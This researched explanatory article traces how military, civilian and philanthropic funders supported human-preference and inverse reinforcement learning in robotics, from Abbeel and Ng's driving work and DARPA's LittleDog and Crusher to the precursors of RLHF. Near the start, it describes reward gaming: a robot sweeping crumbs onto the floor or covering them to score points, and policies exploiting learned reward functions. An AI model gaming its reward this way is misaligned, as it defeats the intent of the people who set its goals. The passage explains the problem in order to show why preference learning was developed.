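# How military and philanthropic funding shaped human-preference learning research in robotics

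## What is human-preference learning in robotics, and who funds it?

Human-preference learning is a family of methods in which a robot or other learning system gets its goals from people rather than from a rule an engineer wrote in full. People may show the robot what to do, score its attempts, or say which of two attempts they prefer. Robotics researchers developed much of this approach during the 2000s and 2010s. Language model developers later made one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage of training.

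US military agencies and civilian science agencies in the United States and Europe funded university laboratories working on human-preference learning in robotics. Companies ran their own research, and in 2015 philanthropists worried about the risks of advanced AI began funding the work too. These funders wanted different things, which may have affected the research. Judging whether it did requires some understanding of the methods, how each funder pays for research, and how much can be learned from the funding acknowledgments in papers.

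### Why robots learn goals from people

A robot arm that cleans the kitchen table after dinner has a policy, a rule that turns its sensor readings into movements. For example, when the sensors detect a crumb, the arm moves the sponge to that spot. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, software adjusts the policy so that the robot collects as much reward as possible. Someone has to supply the reward function, the rule that determines the reward by scoring situations or actions.

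Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this same chore in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to explain why the rule is hard to write. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple function that roughly captures the intention often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. Suppose the engineer awards a point for every crumb that disappears from the camera's view of the table. Sweeping the crumbs onto the floor then scores as well as wiping them up, and so does dropping a napkin over them. The engineer can add penalties for crumbs on the floor, for napkins and for the wine glass that the arm knocked over, but each penalty covers only a failure that someone has already thought of.

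Reward learning avoids this problem by inferring the reward function from human behaviour or judgments. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), for example, a person demonstrates cleaning the table, perhaps by guiding the arm, and software looks for a reward function that would explain those movements. Demonstrations work only if a person can do the task with the robot's body, which is difficult, as Christiano and colleagues point out, when the robot has many joints and a very non-human shape.

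A person who cannot steer the arm can still judge how well it does a task. They can rate a single attempt, say six out of ten, or watch two attempts and pick the better one, which is called a preference comparison. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than absolute scores in some tasks, and equally useful for learning. The difference in ease is plausible, since most people can see which of two tables is cleaner, but few could say whether a half-wiped table deserves a six or a seven.

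### From comparisons to a reward function

A pile of "this one is better" answers is not yet a reward function. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from paired choices. Let the current reward function score every moment of two video clips, and add up the scores within each clip to get the totals $R_1$ and $R_2$. The model then gives the probability that a person will prefer the first clip:

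$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the two clips of the robot at the table have predicted totals of 2 and 1, the probability that a person prefers the first is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1)$, or about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 73%. Only the gap between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference in points is used to estimate who will win.

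In training, engineers use the formula in reverse to infer rewards from people's answers. An algorithm adjusts the reward function until its predicted probabilities fit what people chose. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip, as predicted, and 1.31 if the person picks the second. Less expected answers therefore change the reward function more. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a choice for each clip, and Christiano and colleagues dropped any pair that a person could not compare.

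Christiano and colleagues showed people clips lasting one to two seconds, and people typically took three to five seconds to answer. The policy produced new behaviour while people compared clips of it and the algorithm refitted the reward function used to train the policy. This overlap matters because a policy can exploit a learned reward function just as it can exploit a hand-written one. If nobody has seen a particular trick, the learned function may score it highly. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting comparisons during training kept the system from exploiting such weaknesses.

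The basic formula implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, but real people misclick and lose attention at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. This lowers the 73% prediction to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. The model still makes a deeper simplification by assuming that a single reward function underlies all the answers. If two members of the household disagree about whether the robot should stack the plates, the model treats their disagreement as noise.

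### The funders

The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, funds more research and development than any other federal agency. It accounted for half of the federal total in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Several bodies within it have paid for robot learning. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs time-limited programmes with set goals; in 2016 it described its projects as "finite in duration" but meant to bring lasting change. The three service research offices (the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Army Research Office) fund research at universities. The Army Research Laboratory employs its own scientists and works with universities. The Army Research Office became part of the laboratory in the late 1990s, so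 the two names in a paper can refer to one institution.

The main civilian source of funding in the United States is the National Science Foundation, which supports university science and has no military mission. European public money comes from national research councils and the European Union, including its European Research Council. Companies contribute mainly by employing researchers, but they also give universities grants, hardware and computing credits.

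Safety-motivated philanthropy is much younger. Its two main funders are the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and kept its mission (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Older papers and grants use the old name.

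Coefficient Giving says it has supported AI safety since 2015. It has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all its causes, which range from malaria to farm animals. It chooses causes based on their importance, how little other philanthropic money they attract, and how much additional money could achieve. When a goal is too hard to measure, such as reducing the chance of a catastrophe, its staff use their judgment to compare and rank the options.

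### How the Pentagon buys research

The Pentagon sorts its research budget by type of work. Code 6.1 is basic research and 6.2 is applied research; higher codes, up to 6.8, include prototypes and upgrades to equipment already in use. University work on robot learning falls mostly under the lower codes. The Congressional Research Service counts $18.9 billion for codes 6.1 to 6.3 in fiscal year 2025, or 13% of the department's research, development and testing money.

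The Department of Defense defines basic research as study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". This wording already appeared in the *DoD Financial Management Regulation* (2004), so it covers the robotics programmes of the 2000s as well as recent ones. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) reproduces the fuller text, which limits basic research to fields "related to long-term national security needs". Applied research seeks the means "to meet a recognized and specific need", but does not extend to developing a particular system. A study of how many comparisons a robot needs before it can predict a person's choices would fit under basic research (6.1). Adapting the table-cleaning arm to sort supplies in a field hospital would be closer to applied research (6.2).

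In practice, the line between basic and applied research is blurry. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined a collection of 7,187 Pentagon funding documents from 2007 to 2023, using search tools to pick out calls for close reading. They found that calls for basic research often named military uses. One 2024 fellowship asked for "blue sky" ideas but listed new military capabilities among its objectives, and a Navy call on AI invited basic and applied work together. These documents show what agencies asked for, which may differ from what professors did with the money. But they also show that the military could have a use in mind for research it labeled 6.1, its category for basic research.

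Agencies award much of this money through broad agency announcements, which are public notices that describe a research interest and invite proposals. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Broad agency announcement* (2025), part of the US government's purchasing rules, allows such notices for basic and applied research but not for developing a specific piece of hardware. Scientific reviewers assess each proposal against published criteria. They need not rank proposals against one another, because the applicants are not bidding for the same job. The agency selects proposals mainly on technical merit, importance to its programmes and available funds, so it can reject an excellent proposal that matters little to those programmes.

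DARPA uses two forms of the notice. A programme announcement sets out an area of interest in advance. An office-wide announcement is looser, and DARPA's *Office-wide Broad Agency Announcements* invites ideas that fall outside current priorities but might have value for national security. DARPA's *Funding Opportunities* described both forms in 2009, and the *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026) is a recent example of the looser one.

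The type of funding call can suggest who had the idea for a project. Officials set the problem in a programme call, whereas an office-wide call lets researchers propose their own. This evidence is not conclusive, because Widder and colleagues argue that officials also shape their priorities around what laboratories say they can deliver.

The type of award is another clue. The *FAR Overhaul*, a recent rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, reserves contracts for purchases that directly benefit the government. Under it, agencies should use grants or cooperative agreements when their main aim is to support research for some other public purpose.

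### Tracing who paid

Outsiders learn who paid for a paper mostly from its funding acknowledgment, a note naming the work's supporters. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, tested how reliable these notes are by reading 7,510 British cancer papers from 2011. About 52% named a funder. The team wrote to a sample of authors whose papers named none, and most replied that their employer had covered the work or that it had needed no funding. The team estimated that fewer than 3% of all the papers had outside funding but acknowledged none. This low estimate is reassuring, but it rests on 77 replies, and biomedical authors report their funding relatively often.

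Papers about AI disclose their funding less consistently. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, analysed 104,226 papers that cite AI models and found no funding section or acknowledgment in 44% of the papers they checked. They warn against assuming that these papers had no funding. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. They treat their funding data as a lower bound.

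Neither count is much use for comparing military and philanthropic funders. Trišović and Sivaloganathan put Open Philanthropy in the same "private" group as Google and NVIDIA. Gnewuch and colleagues group non-profit funders with public ones, so a foundation and the Pentagon fall into the same category. Comparing DARPA with Open Philanthropy therefore requires going through the papers one at a time.

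Ready-made databases would not save them this work. Grassano and colleagues found that Web of Science, a large index of journals, had the wrong number of funders for 32% of the cancer papers they checked. In one case, it listed several organisations from a funding note that began with a statement that the study had no funding. The index also has little funding information from before 2008, according to *To Count or not to Count*, a Leiden Madtrics blog post by specialists in research statistics. That gap covers many of the early DARPA-funded papers. The same post shows that totals depend on whether one credits a parent organisation or its branches, which is the difficulty with the Army's laboratory and its research office.

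Grant databases and contracts can provide details that papers usually omit, such as the amount, dates and stated purpose of the funding. Their coverage is limited because they contain only what funders chose or were required to publish, and one award may support a dozen papers or none.

Even together, these records don't always show what each funder paid for. If a paper on the table-cleaning robot thanked the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and Open Philanthropy, a reader could not tell whether the Navy had paid for the robot and two doctoral students or for one plane ticket. The cancer papers that named any funder named 3.3 on average, and Grassano and colleagues could seldom tell which funder had supported which author.

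The note also does not show whether the money came before the idea. The professor may have designed the project in response to a call for proposals, or may have half finished it before finding a call that it fitted. Award dates and early drafts can make one explanation more likely, but they rarely prove it. Large samples do not remove the problem, because funders do not award money at random. For this reason, Trišović and Sivaloganathan present their results as associations.

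Authors tend to thank outside funders but not their own institution for its support, which *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023) also lists among the limits of such data. In company research, this can hide nearly all of the funding. The 2017 paper on preference comparisons lists OpenAI or DeepMind as the affiliation of five of its six authors, and that affiliation may be the only sign that a company paid their salaries. Grassano and colleagues counted only funders that authors had explicitly declared, and did not assume that an employer had paid. This rule is sensible for hospitals and universities, but under it a paper would count as unfunded even if a company laboratory had spent millions on the project without being declared as a funder.

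## What did DARPA pay for when robots learned goals from demonstrations?

The funding notes in early papers on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) point mostly to DARPA projects with practical aims: a software assistant for military staff, a small walking robot and an off-road vehicle. DARPA wanted working machines, and researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon turned to demonstrations because they repeatedly struggled to write good reward functions by hand. However, some well-known papers from the same two groups name no funder, so it is easy to credit DARPA with more than it can be shown to have funded.

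### Before the DARPA contracts

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy the best available and derived three algorithms for finding them. Two assume that the observer knows the expert's whole policy. One of these stores a separate reward for each situation, while the other calculates rewards from weighted features so that it can handle an unlimited number of situations.

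Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes all policies equally good, so it fits a careful driver and a drunk one equally well. Much of the later work consists of different ways around this problem.

The abstract of the 2000 paper that founded IRL names no funder, as is normal for an abstract. The DARPA contracts that supported the follow-up papers came later, so they cannot have funded it. Unless a grant record shows otherwise, the 2000 paper should not count as DARPA-funded.

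### Two minutes of driving

The method that robotics groups took up came from Stanford four years later, in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Abbeel and Ng used highway driving as their example. A good driver balances a safe following distance against speed, a preferred lane, the number of lane changes and other factors. They said they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for "driving well".

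They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Here $\phi(s)$ lists facts about the situation $s$, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has hit something, and $w$ holds the weight of each fact. The software has the list of features but not the weights. For any policy $\pi$, it can estimate the feature expectations, which are the running totals of each feature that the policy builds up on average:

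$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so later moments count for less. A policy's total reward is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. A policy with the same feature expectations as the expert therefore earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are. If the two sets of feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other and the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1, the rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$. The software can therefore perform as well as the expert without discovering what the expert wanted.

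The algorithm gets there by repeated guessing:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is $\epsilon$ or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng gave two versions of step 2. The max-margin version solves a quadratic programme, as a support vector machine does to separate two groups of points. The projection version needs only simple geometry. It keeps a blend of the policies found so far and sets the weights to the difference between the expert's feature expectations and the blend's.

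A made-up example illustrates the projection version. Suppose there are two features, and the expert spends 60% of the time in the right lane and never collides. The starting policy spends 30% of the time in the right lane and 10% colliding. The first weights are the expert's figures minus the starting policy's, +0.3 for the right lane and −0.1 for collisions. The best policy for those weights might stay in the right lane all the time and collide 5% of the time. The closest blend of the two policies to the expert is 44% of this one and 56% of the first, which gives 61% in the right lane and 8% colliding. Nearly all of the remaining gap is collisions, so the next weights are about −0.006 and −0.078, and the next policy will mostly avoid collisions.

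To blend policies, the car picks one at random before each trip, according to set weights, and follows it for the whole trip. A blend could match the expert's averages even if the car was too timid on half its trips and too reckless on the rest. Alternatively, Abbeel and Ng suggested that a person could inspect the collection and pick a policy, since their theory guarantees that at least one of them comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert on the true reward.

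They also proved that the loop finishes. With $k$ features, both versions stop after at most

$$n = O\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2 \epsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. Doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles this bound, and halving the tolerated gap slightly more than quadruples it. A second theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, and it is very cautious. For 64 features, a gap of 10% of the largest possible reward and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 100,000 demonstrations.

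The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In the first, an agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, of which only a few carried a reward. 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three simpler methods that copied the expert's actions directly. The reward-learning agent came close to the expert after a few demonstrations, while the copying methods needed many more, and two of them never caught up. A reward function still applies in squares the expert never visited, where copying gives no guidance. The test suited the method, since the expert was a program acting optimally and its reward was a weighted sum of the features, as the method assumed.

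In the second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at 56 miles an hour, faster than all the other traffic, and could take any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. "Nice" meant avoiding collisions above all and preferring the right lane. "Nasty" meant hitting as many other cars as possible. A third style meant keeping to the right lane but leaving the road to avoid cars, a fourth meant driving off the road and coming back on to hit them, and the last meant staying in the middle lane and ignoring the other cars.

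Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each driving style and chose a policy by inspection. The "Nice" driver never collided and spent 60% of the time in the right lane, and the policy learned from it did nearly the same. The "Nasty" driver was in collision 11.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the policy learned from it. The reward weights also make sense, with collisions weighted −0.08 for the "Nice" style and +0.23 for the "Nasty" style. The algorithm treats both styles the same way because it matches feature counts, and collisions are just one of the features.

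There was no true reward to score the five drivers against, so the claim of success is based on the matching counts and how the driving looked.

### An assistant for commanders

Abbeel and Ng credited "the Department of the Interior/DARPA" under contract NBCHD030010. The Interior Department presumably handled the contract on DARPA's behalf. The contract was most likely part of CALO, a project led by the research institute SRI International to build a software assistant. DARPA (2003) announced the CALO award that July and listed Stanford among SRI's 20 subcontractors, which fits a Stanford paper published in 2004. The announcement gives no contract number, so the match is an inference from the date and the list of partners.

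CALO was part of a larger programme, the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). DARPA awarded SRI $22 million for the first phase of a five-year contract and gave Carnegie Mellon $7 million for a sister project to help managers with email, meetings and office space. According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, a short history of CALO, the programme cost $150 million over five years and involved more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. SRI later drew on the work to create Siri, which Apple bought in 2010.

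DARPA made CALO's military purpose explicit, explaining that the name came from a Latin word for a soldier's assistant. DARPA's *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)* described prototypes that would assist "commanders and staff". Command centres of the time needed hundreds of people to support a few decision-makers, and DARPA hoped that software could make the centres smaller, more mobile and harder to hit. It also expected to save money on reprogramming, since a system that learned could adapt to new circumstances.

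Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a simulated highway, but a general way of inferring trade-offs from behaviour would also suit a programme to build an office assistant. An assistant that arranges a colonel's day has to work out which clashes matter and which meetings can move, and the colonel is unlikely to supply a list of weights. This is a guess at DARPA's reasoning, because Abbeel and Ng mention neither office assistants nor any military use. If the contract was indeed CALO's, DARPA paid for fairly open-ended research inside a programme meant to produce a very specific product.

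### Identical robots and monthly tests

DARPA controlled two robotics programmes it started soon afterwards more tightly. Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR), which began in 2004, dealt with off-road driving, and Learning Locomotion, which began in 2005, dealt with walking over very rough ground. Progress in off-road driving had been slow, with speeds over complex terrain taking about ten years to double, and DARPA expected machine learning to accelerate it.

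In earlier programmes, each team had built or adapted its own robot. This used up money and research time and made results hard to compare, since a good score might reflect better hardware rather than better software. DARPA now bought identical robots for every team in a programme. Each of the eight LAGR teams received two 100-kilogram wheeled vehicles built at Carnegie Mellon. Each of the six Learning Locomotion teams received a LittleDog, a three-kilogram, four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics.

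After three months of practice, teams in DARPA's LAGR program had to submit code for monthly tests. Government staff loaded the code onto an identical robot at their own site and ran the trials. They changed the course every month so that nobody could tune software to one stretch of woodland, and they gave teams full logs of the runs. Each LAGR vehicle came with working baseline software. DARPA used the baseline's speed on a course to gauge how hard the course was, and scored teams relative to that speed.

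To enter LAGR's second phase, a team had to beat the baseline by 10% in two of the last three tests. DARPA deliberately set this requirement low so that teams could try risky ideas, and all eight met it, with speeds 1.2 to 2.2 times the baseline. In the first phase of Learning Locomotion, the robot had to cross obstacles 4.8 centimetres high at 1.2 centimetres a second. The later phases required 7.8 centimetres at 4.2 centimetres a second, and then 10.8 centimetres, almost three-quarters the length of LittleDog's legs, at 7.2 centimetres a second.

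These were fixed thresholds, so the teams were not at first competing for a limited number of places, and DARPA encouraged them to share methods and even code. It planned to cut the Learning Locomotion teams from six to three for the final phase, but *The Stanford LittleDog* (Kolter and Ng, 2010) reports that five took part.

The thresholds covered height and speed, and did not require a robot to learn anything from a person, including what that person wanted. DARPA had also removed the problem of perception from Learning Locomotion by tracking the robot with motion-capture cameras and supplying laser scans of the boards it walked on. That left planning and control, and a planner needs some way to tell a good foothold from a bad one. Reward learning entered the programme as one solution to this engineering problem.

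The programme's rules could also make learning unnecessary. In preliminary experiments, Kolter and Ng found that a learning algorithm could predict the best gait from the nearby terrain. But the official tests gave the software the type of terrain in advance, so the team used a few hand-written rules instead.

### Teaching LittleDog one step at a time

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method needs an expert who can do the whole task, but no one could do this for LittleDog. The robot has 12 joints, and crossing a board of fake rocks takes a long series of footsteps, each of which affects the next. Even an expert with plenty of time could not easily write out the best sequence. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion* (2007), Kolter, Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by asking the expert for less than a full demonstration.

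Their software already planned in layers, first choosing a rough path for the robot's body and then footsteps along it. An expert could advise on each layer separately. Drawing one complete body path across the board was easy enough. When the robot took a bad step, the expert pointed to a better place for that one foot.

Each correction says something about the reward function. If $s'$ is the position that results from the expert's choice and $s''$ is any other position that the robot could have reached with that step, the weights should satisfy

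$$w \cdot \phi(s') \geq w \cdot \phi(s'') + 1 - \xi$$

The features $\phi$ include the slope and roughness of the ground around each foot and the size of the triangle formed by the three feet still on the ground. The slack term $\xi$ allows the expert to be wrong occasionally, with a penalty. A click on a better foothold is very close to a preference comparison. It marks that spot as better than every other spot within reach, so 20 clicks yield far more than 20 comparisons.

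The drawn path should score at least as well as any other path, which produces similar constraints, but there are far too many other paths to list. The algorithm therefore solves the problem with the constraints it has, plans the best path under the resulting weights, and adds a constraint only if that path scores higher than the drawn one. Kolter and colleagues linked the two layers by assuming that the reward for a body position is the average reward of the foot positions that go with it, so both kinds of advice adjust the same weights.

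The training set was one body path and 20 footstep corrections, collected in about ten minutes on a fairly easy board. With both kinds of demonstration, LittleDog crossed a much harder board, not used in training, in 35 seconds. With the footstep corrections alone, it took a roundabout route and finished in 46 seconds. With the path alone, or with no learning, it fell over. The team had earlier spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand, and none of those attempts did significantly better than the learned one.

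Only one time is given for each condition, with no measure of variation across runs, so the gap between 35 and 46 seconds deserves less weight than the falls. In a separate simulated test, the layered method did better when data was scarce, as it usually is with a real robot, but ordinary apprenticeship learning overtook it when given enough data. Kolter and colleagues noted that the fastest time by any team in DARPA's public evaluations was 39 seconds, on terrain they thought comparable, but warned that a direct comparison was difficult.

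DARPA's Learning Locomotion programme, which Kolter and colleagues credited under contract FA8650-05-C-7261, supplied the robot, the boards and the task. Using that robot also created the problem that led them to go beyond full demonstrations. Still, reward learning was a modest part of what the contract bought. Stanford University thanks DARPA on its LittleDog project page and lists six resulting papers, only one of which has apprenticeship learning in its title. The others cover topics such as stereo vision, smooth leg movements and following a path.

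### The helicopter with no named funder

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues at Stanford fitted a 13-pound competition model helicopter with sensors and made it perform flips, rolls and two kinds of "funnel". A funnel is a fast, tilted circle flown with the nose or tail pointing at the centre. The helicopter held the tail-in funnel for twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres, whereas expert pilots could keep that up for one or two.

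The helicopter was a success for learning from demonstrations, but IRL played a smaller part in it than one might think. The reward function had 24 features, including errors in position and abrupt changes in the controls. The team recorded a pilot and ran the 2004 algorithm to find the weights, but the intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. A bad intermediate policy is harmless in a driving simulator but crashes a real helicopter.

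So the researchers set the weights by hand. They compared each flight with the pilot's, found the features that differed most, and raised or lowered the weights on those features. They said this followed the algorithm's philosophy but not its strict formulation. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation. When the real helicopter wobbled in a way the pilot's flips did not, they increased the penalty for sudden changes in the controls. The team used demonstrations more directly in its model of how the helicopter moves, which it built from recorded flights.

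The acknowledgments thank the pilot, who also worked on the electronics, and a colleague who helped with the vision system, but they name no funder. DARPA is a plausible source of the money for the helicopter and salaries because it had recently supported closely related work by Abbeel and Ng. However, a contract that supported one paper in 2004 may have had no connection with a helicopter in 2006, and the university or a civilian agency could equally have paid.

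### From hiding in the trees to Crusher

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon ran into the same difficulty with outdoor driving. Their robots had one system that described the terrain and another that planned the lowest-cost route across it. To connect the two, engineers had to assign each kind of ground a cost, which is a negative reward. They set these costs by adjusting numbers and watching what the robot did.

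*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) describes a way for software to infer the costs from example routes. The demonstrated route must have a lower total cost than every alternative, by a margin that grows as the routes differ more. In the simplest version, an alternative with two map squares that the expert did not use must cost at least 2 more, and one with 100 such squares must cost at least 100 more. The margin rules out the useless solution of setting every cost to zero. When no set of costs can meet every requirement, the method accepts some violations and keeps them small.

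The algorithm finds the costs by planning a route with its current estimates and comparing it with the expert's. If the planned route crosses more grass than the expert's, the algorithm raises the cost of grass. If the expert used more road, it lowers the cost of road. During training, it also temporarily lowers the cost of squares that the expert avoided. This makes bad routes score better, so the learned costs have to favor the expert's route by a margin.

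Ratliff and colleagues thought Abbeel and Ng's approach of matching feature expectations made most sense when the expert really was maximising some reward in one environment. Their own method, maximum margin planning, only tries to reproduce the expert's choices, and it can learn from examples on several maps and then plan on a new one. It also produces a single set of costs and so a single plan, whereas the 2004 method could end with a random choice between policies.

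They tried it on satellite images. When the one example route kept to the road, the planner followed roads in a part of the map it had not trained on. It learned to "hide" in the trees when the example kept to the woods instead. As with "Nasty", changing the demonstration was enough to change the goal. They also tested the method on laser scans of the ground made from a helicopter, comparing it with software that only predicted the expert's next move. That software predicted individual moves with 70 to 85% accuracy but produced poor routes, because small mistakes add up over a long journey.

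Ratliff and Bagnell acknowledged "partial support" from DARPA's contract for learning locomotion, so money for a walking robot helped to pay for a paper whose experiments were about driving routes. The mathematics carries over easily to walking, because a planner can score a foothold just as it can score a patch of grass. Kolter and colleagues borrowed the idea of a growing margin for some of their own LittleDog experiments. They could have found it without DARPA's rules on sharing, because Ratliff and colleagues had published the method at a conference.

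Silver and Bagnell's *Solving Real Problems on a Real System* describes how the method moved from the early "stealthy" routes to Crusher, a large off-road vehicle that DARPA sponsored and Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center built. According to *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010), the programme aimed to cross rough country safely in the least possible time, between waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometres apart.

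Crusher could drive over boulders and through ditches and dense vegetation, so it needed to weigh obstacles against each other, for instance how much undergrowth to push through to avoid a small ditch. Sorting the ground into "passable" and "impassable" did little to help with this. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, observe that people are good at driving off-road but bad at explaining their preferences. They extended maximum margin planning so that the penalty for crossing terrain no longer had to be a weighted sum of features, and applied it to overhead images and to data from Crusher's own cameras and laser scanners.

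Preparing a test site from overhead images took one to two days by hand, while drawing example routes took one to two hours. Silver and colleagues timed both methods on a site of two square kilometres, where the manual approach took an hour of expert work and the examples took 12 minutes. The learned map also gave a better match to routes that a person had drawn separately. Crusher drove more than 600 kilometres on learned maps while the sponsor observed.

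Demonstrations saved more time for the onboard sensors. Over more than three years, engineers had made 145 changes to the structure of the hand-built cost function and over 300 to its parameters. Silver and colleagues estimated that this work took easily hundreds of hours. The demonstrations took a few hours and covered about three kilometres of driving.

The learned version did not work safely at first. Crusher had one planner for the overall route and another for immediate steering. When the team learned costs with the route planner, the vehicle drove faster than with the hand-built costs but needed twice as many emergency stops. Learning with the steering planner brought the stops back down to a similar rate. The team then replaced each demonstrated path with the closest manoeuvre the planner could perform. In a comparison covering over 150 kilometres, this made Crusher slightly faster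 than the hand-tuned system (an average commanded speed of 3.39 metres a second against 3.24), with no significant difference in stops. Silver and colleagues call the final result a slight improvement in performance for far less human effort, which seems about right.

DARPA and the Army both paid for the research on Crusher's learning system. Silver and colleagues name a DARPA contract titled "Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle - PerceptOR Integration" and an Army Research Laboratory contract for a robotics alliance. The vehicle itself can fairly be called a DARPA project.

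### What taxi drivers prefer

Of the Carnegie Mellon methods, the one closest to later work on human comparisons has the least documented funding. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey criticised both earlier approaches in a one-page abstract from 2007, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Maximum margin planning runs into trouble when the demonstrations are noisy and no single policy is clearly best. Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to prefer any one of the many mixtures of behaviour that can produce the same feature counts.

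Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture that matches the expert's feature counts and otherwise assumes as little as possible. "As little as possible" has a precise meaning here, which is that the probabilities over routes have the highest entropy, or are as spread out as the counts allow. The answer turns out to have a simple form. If route $\xi$ has feature counts $f_\xi$, and $w$ now holds the costs of those features, the probability that the expert takes the route is

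$$p(\xi) = \frac{e^{-w \cdot f_\xi}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{-w \cdot f_{\xi'}}}$$

Lower-cost routes are more likely, and routes with the same cost are equally likely. With only two routes, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with negative costs as the scores. In effect, Ziebart and colleagues treated a demonstration as a noisy choice of one route over all the others, so a driver taking the slow road one day was less likely but no longer a contradiction.

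Training adjusts the costs until the model's predicted routes have the same average feature counts as the real ones. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, using features such as road type and number of lanes. They then used it to recommend routes that included some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic.

The 2007 abstract names no funder and does not connect the taxi data with a DARPA programme. Bagnell also worked on maximum margin planning and Crusher, but that does not show that the same funders paid for the taxi research. Its civilian subject does not prove that the money was civilian either, since DARPA helped to pay for Abbeel and Ng's simulated highway.

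## Who paid for learning from human ratings and comparisons?

DARPA helped pay for TAMER, an early method for training software with a person's live ratings, through a programme meant to produce machines that soldiers could teach. The funding for research on learning from comparisons is harder to trace. Christiano and colleagues drew most directly on two papers from 2012. European Union and French public money supported one, but the funders of the other, which came from the United States, are unconfirmed. The closest forerunners of RLHF may have been mainly European and civilian, but the evidence is inconclusive.

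### Software that soldiers could teach

In 2006, DARPA introduced a programme called Bootstrapped Learning, which aimed to build an "electronic student" that people could teach instead of program. Its manager, Dan Oblinger, argued that missions and enemy tactics changed too quickly for the usual cycle of software updates. He wrote in *Bootstrapped Learning* (2006), a set of slides about the programme, that "any military hardware with a CPU, sensors, and actuators, should be field trainable".

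His main example was an intelligence officer who suspects that people are moving bomb materials from truck to truck. The officer points out trucks that are parked back to back and others that are not, shows a drone how to photograph the inside of a truck, and tells it to spend at most 5% of its time on this. According to Nextgov's *DARPA leads new AI research* (2007), whenever a mission's requirements changed, drones at the time had to return to base for reprogramming and then go through months of testing.

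Oblinger distinguished this from most machine learning, which looks for patterns that nobody fully knows. Here the teacher already knows the task and only has to communicate it.

DARPA planned to measure the electronic student against human students. Both would take a test, work through the same staged lessons and take the test again. If people improved by 40 points and the software by 30, the software would score 75%. DARPA would keep some courses hidden until the test to stop teams from tailoring their software to one subject.

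SRI, which also led the CALO project, won the contract to build the student. DARPA initially committed $5.4 million, whereas Nextgov put the first 15 months at $10 million. Agencies often fund contracts in instalments, which may explain the difference. The contract covered many ways of teaching, including explanations, gestures and demonstrations. It also called for software that could learn from scores given as feedback, as TAMER does.

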